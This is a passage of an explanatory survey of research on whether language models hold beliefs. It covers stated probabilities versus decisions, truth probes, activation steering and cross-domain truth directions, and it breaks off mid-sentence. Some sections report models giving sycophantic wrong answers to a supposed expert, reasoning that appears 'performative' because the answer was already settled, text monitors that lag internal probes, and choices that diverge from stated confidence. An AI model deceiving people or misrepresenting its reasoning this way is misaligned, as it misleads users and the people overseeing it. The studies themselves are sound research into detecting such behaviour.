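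Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number for each case could predict many of a model's answers about it. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the werewolves' team, and judged whether a particular player was on that team. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

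For each case, they asked for 16 outputs in separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, and two were answers on five-point scales. The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came without further guidance, while twelve came in matched sets of three. For example, the model might have to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent, accept a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise, or treat a missed case as four times as costly as an unnecessary screening. These should all produce the same decision. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one has an average gain of

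p × r − (1 − p)

for someone with credence p, which is positive when p is above 1 / (r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

They then assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the probability of saying yes to decision j is

logit P(yes to decision j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The slope βⱼ must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ / βⱼ, and the slope determines how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose the point is z = 0.2. With a slope of 4, the model says yes 90 percent of the time when z is 0.3 and 4 percent of the time when z is 0.1. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 57 and 40 percent, so its choices say little about its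 degree of belief.

These restrictions are essential because, if the equation could take any form, one number could encode any pattern of answers, including incoherent ones. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers per case and more flexible curves, but neither improved the predictions.

After fitting the equation on some cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also used the decisions to estimate z and predict the judgments. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, for which guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. For the most capable models, the predictions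 also remained accurate for a domain or a way of posing the decision that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance above guessing that all the other answers achieved together. If the other answers gave a concordance of 0.9, for example, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. In weak models it recovered considerably less.

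Weak models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other terms. Risk aversion might explain this, so it isn't necessarily irrational, but an observer who assumed that such a model followed its instructions exactly would predict its decisions badly. The strongest model that Smolin and Wilder show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds and differed little between framings.

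### What the sampled reasoning adds

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and chance affects what they write. To measure this effect, Smolin and Wilder gave two mid-range models 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, which didn't have to end in a number, and then five probabilities after each piece, for a total of 750 probabilities per model and domain. About half of the variation among the probabilities for a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

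Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece. Each instance seems to begin from a starting point set by the model and move away from it as it reasons. Before the assistant has thought about a difficult patient's case, the best description of its belief may be a spread of probabilities that it could arrive at.

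### Which standards the experiment tests

The experiment mainly tests two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, coherence and use, both in a behavioural form. It shows that a capable assistant's statements and decisions fit together when made in separate conversations. It also provides some evidence of uniformity, because an equation fitted in two domains worked in the third. But it doesn't test negations, conjunctions or paraphrases in general, and it covers only single decisions about questions with two possible answers.

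It also doesn't show that an internal state with the content "this patient probably has kidney disease" produces the answers. All 16 prompts contain the same profile, so separate mechanisms for stating probabilities, judging bets and recommending tests could each respond to the patient's age and blood pressure. Their outputs would then agree across patients even if the mechanisms shared nothing that resembles a belief. The answers also move together when the reasoning varies and the profile stays the same, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but each mechanism could be responding to the visible text of the shared reasoning. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

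### When choices reveal more than statements

Other experiments have found mismatches between what models say and what they do. In 2025, Arka Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in the direction that their stated confidence implied, and concluded that confidence and actions don't align. It is hard to decide what counts as a mismatch. An assistant that gives an event a probability of 60 percent but refuses a bet on it at two to one may be averse to losses, or may not have used that probability when deciding.

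Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test this without assuming anything about the model's preferences. Their test has two conditions. The first, which Wilder describes, is that a model's choice should give no information about the truth beyond what its stated probability gives. The second is that its choices should shift systematically as the stated probability rises. They prove that when a model meets both conditions, an approximately rational agent who sincerely held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data.

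GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each did four medical tasks in which they could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained information about the true diagnosis that was missing from the stated probabilities. Adding the choice reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by 15 percent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 percent for the other three. The choices moved clearly in line with the stated probabilities in nine combinations, and moved the wrong way at some point in only one, a Llama combination.

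These results agree with Smolin and Wilder's more than the paper's title suggests. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check, using the belief inferred from all 16 outputs instead of one stated probability. In their capable models, the decisions carried little information about the truth beyond that belief. Both experiments suggest that mismatches between statements and choices shrink as models improve, although Yamin and colleagues tested too few models to establish a trend. Passing such tests wouldn't rule out deception, because a model that consistently acted on a false report, even if only during testing, would look sincere.

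Assistants seem to be worse at reporting the reasons for their choices. In experiments where models chose between profiles with several attributes, a simple fitted rule predicted new choices well. But the attribute that a model named as most important only sometimes matched the one that best explained its choices. The researchers call this "superficial belief". An assistant could therefore state its credence fairly well and still be poor at reporting what led to its decision.

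### Do the stated probabilities obey the rules?

A decision-maker can act faithfully on probabilities that don't fit together. Yamin and colleagues tested for this using the rule that a credence should equal the average of the credences one would have after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(disease) = P(disease | high) × P(high) + P(disease | low) × P(low)

Suppose an assistant says a patient has a 20 percent chance of having diabetes. It also says the chance would be 50 percent if a glucose test came back high and 15 percent if it came back low, and that the test has a 30 percent chance of coming back high. The last three answers imply that the patient's chance of having diabetes is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.255, not 0.20. The models typically made much larger errors of this kind than a conventional statistical model did. None of them was consistently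 the best, not even those whose choices fitted their statements well.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar difference. When researchers asked for a model's beliefs in separate conversations, the answers often broke basic rules, such as the rule that equivalent descriptions get the same probability. Stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, where a model can match its earlier answers.

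Even one reply can contain a contradiction. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 confirming in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, telling the user that this was incorrect, and then correcting itself. They suspect the model had learned both that the assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to say "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like tricks. A credence calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of the reply would suggest that the assistant thought the sum was wrong, although its reasoning suggests otherwise.

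Results on updating are mixed too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that in five families of base models, the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models answering without written reasoning failed to update accurately, whatever their family or year of release, even in a simple setting with an exact solution. These findings are compatible, since a large model can be closer to Bayes' rule than a small one and still be far from it.

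In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate new evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation, and Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. For example, suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 0.1 and rates a symptom as three times as likely in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.25 for a patient with the symptom. If the symptom is really nine times as likely, the right answer is 0.5, and a model that guessed 0.5 would be more accurate but less coherent than one that applied Bayes' rule to its own estimates.

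A credence can also drift without any new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which a model repeatedly conditions on its own answers. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 0.6. If it would move to 0.8 after drawing A and to 0.3 after drawing B, its expected next probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches its starting probability, as it should. If it would move to 0.9 and 0.4 instead, the expected value is 0.7, so the model becomes more confident in A on average, though it has seen only its own answers. The paper reports that models drifted in this way at first and settled into a coherent distribution after enough repetitions. Training the models further to discourage drift reduced it substantially without lowering accuracy.

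Capability therefore explains only part of the disagreement between these results and Smolin and Wilder's. It accounts fairly well for framing effects and for mismatches between statements and choices, but is a less reliable guide to whether probabilities are consistent with one another. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) found that larger size alone didn't make models' beliefs more consistent as a text grew longer, though further training on code and mathematics did. Some of the disagreement also comes from the questions, because Smolin and Wilder asked about one event in many ways, and a model can handle this well without relating that event correctly to others.

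### Describing a probability and acting it out

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give a strong reason not to measure the assistant's credence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, and it answered A in all 200 separate attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of attempts.

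Post-training seems largely responsible. Jang and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the requested distribution and the one a model produced. In one family of models whose developers released every stage of training, the gap was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of post-training. In another family, extra pre-training on code didn't increase the gap.

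When Jang and colleagues asked models to describe the distribution instead, the models did so almost perfectly, though this is unimpressive where the prompt had already given the numbers. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The model's estimates differed from the real results by an average of 0.22 when it was asked directly how people had answered, and by 0.46 when it played many different respondents one at a time.

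Someone can have sound beliefs without being able to imitate a weighted coin. A person who is 70 percent sure that the answer is "yes" will say "yes" every time, because it remains the better answer. Similarly, the choices of Smolin and Wilder's strongest models switched fairly abruptly around a threshold. For the assistant persona, then, a stated probability is usually better evidence of credence than the share of "yes" answers. Jang and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4o and small open models, so newer assistants may be better at sampling, but the share of "yes" answers would remain a doubtful measure because an assistant would still have reason to give the better answer every time.

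### How accurate is stated confidence?

An assistant could pass every test of consistency between its statements and choices and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it estimates patients' risk of disease and always triples the correct odds, so that it reports 0.25 when the right credence is 0.1 and 0.75 when the right credence is 0.5. Its bets, recommendations and stated probabilities could all agree, and it would rank patients correctly by risk. But only 10 percent of the patients it gave a 25 percent chance of disease would have it.

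Smolin and Wilder have the true outcome for each case but don't report how well the stated probabilities were calibrated. Yamin and colleagues treat calibration as a separate question. After they adjusted the stated probabilities to match the actual frequencies of disease, the choices still contained information that the probabilities lacked, so the mismatch wasn't just due to the probabilities being too high or too low.

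It is still unclear how well the strongest current assistants meet the accuracy standard on calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models are typically overconfident, but they measured confidence by the share of a model's answers that agreed. The assistant's stated confidence could be better or worse calibrated than that.

Checking related facts can show whether a confident, correct answer is isolated. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes estimating whether a belief is structured, that is, whether it fits with what the model says about neighbouring facts. Suppose a model with a structured belief answers each neighbouring question correctly 90 percent of the time, and a model without one 50 percent. If the questions are independent, five correct answers multiply the odds that the belief is structured by (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19. This check would be less useful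 for a popular myth, because the neighbouring claims may be part of the same myth.

A wrong answer from the assistant is as ambiguous as one from the raw mixture. Marks and colleagues compare it to a line in a story where a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may not know the right temperature, or may know it and have written a character who doesn't. The assistant could state the same confidence in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from the network's activations.

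## Probes that read truth from activations

Truth probes read a model's activations instead of its text, so they could show whether a model that gives a wrong answer still contains the right one.

### How to build and check a probe

Researchers train a truth probe on activations recorded while the model reads true and false statements, usually one vector for each statement. Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four standards, explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) why this vector usually comes from the end of the sentence. Information moves only forward through a text, so in "The earth is round" the vector for "The" can't reflect the words after it, while the vector for "round" can reflect the whole claim. They used late layers because a model probably has to work out what a sentence means before judging whether it is true.

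The probe turns the vector into a number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, it computes

p = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, θ is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. The product θ · h measures how far h lies along the direction, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only θ and b, until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

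Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use an even simpler method, which needs no gradual adjustment. They take the direction that leads from the average false statement to the average true one:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

Suppose activation vectors had two components instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction is (2, 0), and the halfway point between the averages is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 4) lies 0.5 past the halfway point in the first component. Its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the probe gives it σ(1) = 0.73. The statement's unusual second component, which might reflect its subject or length, does not affect the score.

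Reading the 0.73 as the model's credence would be a mistake without further evidence, because training penalizes the probe, but not the model, for bad numbers. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions.

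Good results on the training statements prove little, so researchers also test the probe on new statements, preferably from subjects left out of the training entirely. They can also train a second probe of the same kind on randomly shuffled labels. If the second probe fits those labels almost as well, probes of this kind can memorize their training data, and the first probe's fit to the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

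Researchers also need fresh data after choosing where in the network to look, because the best of many probes can score above chance by luck. Each layer's attention mechanism has several units called heads, which move different information between tokens. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads. If a probe on each head guessed independently on the same 200 test statements, the best one would still score about 61 percent.

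### Training for accuracy and training for consistency

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes only for accuracy. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." Their probes were small neural networks rather than single directions. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used activations from five layers in each of two models with about 7 billion parameters, and trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. A probe that had learned only facts about animals would have failed this test.

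Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure on a 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model. Their probes classified between 69 and 97 percent of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. They kept the best of ten probes each time, so these figures are slightly inflated.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their motive was that people can't label the claims they most want a probe for, because they don't know whether those claims are true. But they do know that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. For each question they therefore recorded the model's activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

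(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. To stop the probe from just detecting the word "yes" or "no", Burns and colleagues first subtracted each group's average activation. The method can't determine which end of the resulting direction means "true", so they scored it by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. No probe could therefore score below 50 percent.

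Across ten sets of questions, these probes averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. Starting the prompts with several wrongly answered questions had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, as if it were continuing the text of someone who gets things wrong. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In at least this one case, the probe could still read the right answer from the activations when the model's output had got worse.

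However, the numbers from such a probe can't serve as credences. A probe that gives 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" is perfectly consistent, but the second term of the training loss adds a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce that penalty to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme values however uncertain the model is. At best, then, this method identifies which claims a model accepts.

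### Why the probes failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained almost no negations. They negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then tested probes from three layers of LLaMA.

| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy on scientific facts | Accuracy on companies |
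|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, on other subjects | Plain | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Plain, on other subjects | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Plain, on all subjects, plus negations from the other column's subject | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For scientific facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to roughly 40 to 60 percent. The last row is more damaging, because those probes were trained on the plain version of every test statement and several hundred labelled negations on another subject, yet did only a little better than guessing.

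A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 18 percent. The probes scored between that and chance, which is 50 percent, so they probably relied in part on something that a negation leaves unchanged, possibly how familiar or likely the words are. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that a large Llama 2 model assigns to its text. It was 0.85 for statements that a city is in some country and −0.63 for the same statements with "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, because Paris and France often occur together. A probe for likely text would therefore appear to detect truth very well on plain statements but score below chance on negated ones.

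Probes trained for consistency failed even more clearly. Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on pairs of simple statements and their negations, and accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. At one layer, the probe gave plain statements an average score of 0.99 and negated statements an average of 0.01. These scores were very confident, and each pair added up to about 1, as the rules of probability require, but the probe had learned to detect the word "not". This happened even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation, as Burns and colleagues prescribe.

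Better training data can fix the failure on negations. *Truth is Universal* addresses that failure with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy, so the activations of at least some models do contain the information that the earlier probes missed. But *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that, in tests on 16 models, common probing methods didn't provide a reliable direction that transferred to new data, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. It proposes a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither, and reports that the models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. An ordinary probe treats falsehood as the low end of a scale of truth, so it would misdescribe such models.

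On questions with settled answers, truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed, and more negations can't separate them. "Penguins cannot fly" is both true and widely believed, so a probe for common belief would pass every test with "not". It could also be consistent, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both always add up to 1. Where the labels contain mistakes, such a probe could even score higher than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, which is the popular view but not clearly correct.

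A researcher can rule out that a probe is tracking common belief by including popular misconceptions in the data, but expert consensus would still fit the labels, as it did for the idealized author. No set of statements that people can label correctly rules out every such alternative to truth, which is why Levinstein and Herrmann wanted evidence about what the model does with the state a probe has found.

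### Editing the activations

Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Llama 2 provided early evidence of this kind. They first looked for where the model might store whether a statement is true. Their prompt contained two example statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label. They ran the model on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they ran the Chicago version, replaced the activation at one position and layer with the one from the Toronto run, and measured how far the model shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every position and layer.

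Replacing activations mattered in three places. The first was the city's name, as expected, since replacements there turn Chicago into Toronto. The second was the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the word the model is about to output. The third was the end of the statement and its full stop. The word "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so the activations there must contain information from earlier in the sentence. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that these activations hold a summary of the statement, including whether it is true.

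They trained probes on the activations at this position, then steered the model by moving those activations along a probe's direction. Moving them towards "true" made the model treat false statements as true, and moving them the other way had the opposite effect. We can judge the size of such an effect by comparing it with the effect of changing the statement itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is −4 for a statement about Chicago and 4 for the same statement about Toronto. An edit to the activations that raises the Chicago figure to 2 has 6/8, or 75 percent, of the effect of changing the city.

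The result is more convincing than a change in output alone because the edits were made at the end of the statement, before the model had read the request for a verdict, so they didn't act directly on the activations that encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting likely text rather than truth. They trained some probes on plain statements together with their negations, for which likelier statements tend to be false, and others on non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. They conclude that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements, and not just how probable the text is.

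They also found that probes with similar accuracy can differ in how much their directions affect the model. Logistic regression, the usual training method, finds the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones. If the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another feature, such as the size of a city, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. The tilted probe classifies well, but its direction no longer matches the one along which the model represents truth. A probe that used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements was about as accurate, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer it, but steering along its direction had more effect on the model's outputs.

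### One study of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard measured all four standards on decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and underlie today's chat assistants. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results) and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate across the models. The truth directions were consistent across domains when the training data were diverse. The results for individual heads were particularly encouraging.

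The accuracy measure comes closest to what Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind, because a probe that is sensitive to truth in labelled statements produces the correct classifications they require. However, the measure has the same limits as the labels.

To test coherence, Mendozza and Søgaard used calibrated probes and tested probes across datasets. Calibration lets us read a probe's outputs as probabilities, so it makes sense to check whether those for a claim and its negation add up to 1. But a calibrated probe can still be incoherent, because calibration concerns how well its probabilities match the facts, not whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to every plain statement in a set where half are true. It gives each negation either 0.9 or 0.1, and the negations turn out to be true 90 percent and 10 percent of the time, respectively. The probe is perfectly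 calibrated on both the statements and the negations, yet its values for a claim and its negation always add up to 1.4 or 0.6.

Transfer between datasets is also an indirect measure of coherence. If a probe is right about 90 percent of plain statements and 90 percent of their negations, its outputs may be contradictory on as many as 20 percent of the pairs, if its errors all fall on different pairs, or on none, if they fall on the same ones. A model that falsely believed Chicago to be in Canada should also reject the statement that Chicago is not in Canada, so a probe reading that belief would make two errors on the accuracy test and be fully coherent. To measure coherence as Herrmann and Levinstein define it, researchers have to compare the probe's values for related sentences pair by pair, including the ones it gets wrong, and do the same for conjunctions and paraphrases. A moderate result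 on an indirect measure could mean either that the model's representation is somewhat incoherent or that the probe reads a coherent one imperfectly.

The uniformity result depends on the diverse training data, which could explain it in two ways. Diverse examples may help the probe ignore features peculiar to one subject and find a direction that the model uses for all of them. Or the probe may have combined several directions. For example, a model might represent the truth of statements about cities in one component of its activations and the truth of statements about numbers in another, with +1 for true and −1 for false in each. A probe that adds the two components would work perfectly on both subjects, although the model represents their truth separately.

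The combined probe would read cities and numbers in the same way, as Herrmann and Levinstein require, but it would be useless on a third subject with its own component. The most relevant test is therefore how well a probe does on subjects absent from its training data, however diverse that data was.

Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, such as being caused by evidence and leading to suitable actions. On that view, the results for use matter a great deal, because use is the only one of the four tests that involves changing the state, by steering, and observing the consequences. Accuracy, coherence and uniformity could all be high in a state that has no effect on the model's output.

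### Answers that come before the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can compare a probe's readings with text that is supposed to show how the model reaches its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

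At each point in the model's reasoning, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict its final answer in three ways. A probe read the activations up to that point. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning off and made the model choose immediately. A separate language model, the monitor, read only the text and judged whether the reasoning had settled on an answer. Simple linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, because no single position consistently holds the answer in a long text. The researchers instead used probes that learn how much weight to give each token and combine the activations from all of them.

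On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, well before the monitor could predict the answer. On a question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90 percent as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In 215 of this model's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent throughout.

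On the harder science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions but only 0.012 on the science questions, where the monitor reading the text improved at almost the same rate as the probe reading the activations. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so a noticeable gap remained even on the science questions.

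Visible changes of mind were usually genuine too. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization were about half as common in the highly confident responses as in the others. In a question about the output of some Python code, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent. Its prediction switched to another option around the time the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. In some conditions reconsideration tended to follow a shift in the probe's output, and in others it tended to come first.

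Boppana and colleagues trained these probes, unlike the truth probes, to predict the answer the model would eventually give, whether or not it was correct. The probes therefore read something closer to a decision about what to say than a judgment about what is true. The two coincide when the model is trying to answer correctly. If a prompt told the model to answer wrongly, these probes should predict the wrong answer, while a truth probe should still indicate the right one.

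The experiment still gives some support to the case for examining a model's activations. Someone reading only the text would have thought DeepSeek-R1 was undecided about the "New World Order" question for most of its reasoning, and forced answering confirmed the general pattern without a probe. The probe's confidence was also well calibrated, even on the science questions, which weren't in its training data. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on recall questions as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence, they kept 97 percent of the original accuracy and saved 68 percent of the tokens, so most of the text they cut had evidently made no difference to the answer.

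### When steering reveals a belief

Steering shows that a direction affects the output. Many directions do, including ones unrelated to truth, and a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model. So researchers should at least compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

A harder problem is that several states could produce the same effect on a question like Marks and Tegmark's. If steering makes a model call a false statement true, the direction may represent the truth of the statement. It may also represent a readiness to agree with whatever the text says, or a tendency to output the word "true". Further questions would separate these possibilities, since they lead to different predictions for a push towards "true":

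| What the direction represents | "True or false?" | "Is the claim correct?" | "Is the claim mistaken?" | Advice that depends on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | More "true" | More "yes" | More "no" | Changes to fit the claim |
| Readiness to agree | More "true" | More "yes" | More "yes" | No particular change |
| Output of the word "true" | More "true" | Little change | Little change | Little change |

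Advice is the most demanding of these tests. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone who wants to save money and is choosing between two similar record players, priced at $50 and $75. If a researcher edits the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, the model should recommend the $75 player and explain that it is cheaper. A model that the edit had merely damaged might also recommend the $75 player, but there would be no reason to expect that explanation. Conversely, correcting a false belief should make the model better at tasks that depend on it, which random damage almost never does.

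How much of the text the edit covers also matters. If researchers add the truth direction at every token, they push every statement towards "true", including pairs that contradict each other. No coherent set of beliefs includes both statements in such a pair, and the model might just seem to accept whatever it is told. An edit at the end of one statement is a better test because it should change only one belief and whatever depends on it. If the edit made the model treat Chicago as a Canadian city, the model should also give prices there in Canadian dollars but still place Paris in France.

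The two ways of editing activations have opposite weaknesses. When Marks and Tegmark replaced an activation from the Chicago prompt with one from the Toronto prompt, the new activation was one the network had produced itself, but it could also carry other information about Toronto. Moving along a truth direction changes much less, but it can create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so the model's response may not reflect how it normally works. Agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone. If steering fails, the network may still use the information, because it may hold it in several places and keep using the copies that the researchers didn't edit.

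Even a model that passed all these tests might be acting on what Friedman and Duede call acceptance rather than belief. An edit to what a model merely accepts for the length of a conversation could have all the effects in the first row of the table. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the edit in conversations with different purposes and stakes.

Steering could also settle whether a single internal state lies behind an assistant's stated probabilities, bets and recommendations, which Smolin and Wilder's experiment on kidney disease left open. Suppose a probe reads a credence of 0.08 that a patient has the disease, and researchers edit the activations so that it reads 0.15. If the model acts on the credence that the probe reads, its stated probability should rise to about 0.15. It should now screen the patient when the instructions set the threshold at 10 percent, and its bets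 should change at the corresponding odds. Its decisions at thresholds of 5 and 20 percent should stay the same. If the model instead works out each answer separately from the patient's profile, editing one of those processes would change only some of the answers.

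## Whether one truth direction serves every domain

Mendozza and Søgaard found consistent truth directions across domains when they trained on diverse data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth as well as the subject. They propose that a model's activations contain truth directions that range from those that work in almost every domain to those that work in only one.

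### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues had a language model write several hundred simple claims of each of four types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (the Earth orbits the Sun), logical (99 is less than 100) and fictional (Peter Pan can fly). The model also wrote false versions, some by adding "not" and others by changing a number or swapping in a wrong detail, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a single word. For a fifth type, ethical claims, the researchers took short descriptions of actions from an existing collection and followed each with "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong."

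They also tested two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked a model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they used honest cases in which the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model repeated it. Because the model agrees with the expert in both cases, a probe can't identify the lies by detecting agreement. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched 8.5 percent of the time, and less often when it had been confident.

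Expectation-inverted lies occur when literal truth and honesty differ. For example, if two people have agreed to say the opposite of what they mean, a true sentence would mislead, and a probe for literal truth would classify it differently from a probe for honesty.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes scored above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on and transferred well among the five types of truth. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But probes from other domains scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them.

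The good transfer to fiction slightly complicates the search for beliefs. A probe that rates "Peter Pan can fly" as true isn't simply detecting what the model takes the real world to be like, since no real person can fly like that. The model may treat the claim as short for "in the story, Peter Pan can fly", which is true.

The failure on sycophancy also has more than one explanation. The model may still represent its original answer as correct, but along a direction that the other probes don't read. Or the expert may have persuaded it. A person who defers to a physics professor isn't lying, and the model deferred more when it was less sure. If the expert persuaded the model, a probe for belief should rate the new answer as true, and its low score would come from the labels. The success of the jointly trained probe doesn't settle which explanation is right, because that probe may detect only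 a conflict between the expert's answer and the answer the model would have given alone.

### Measuring whether two probes agree

The usual way to compare two probe directions a and b is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

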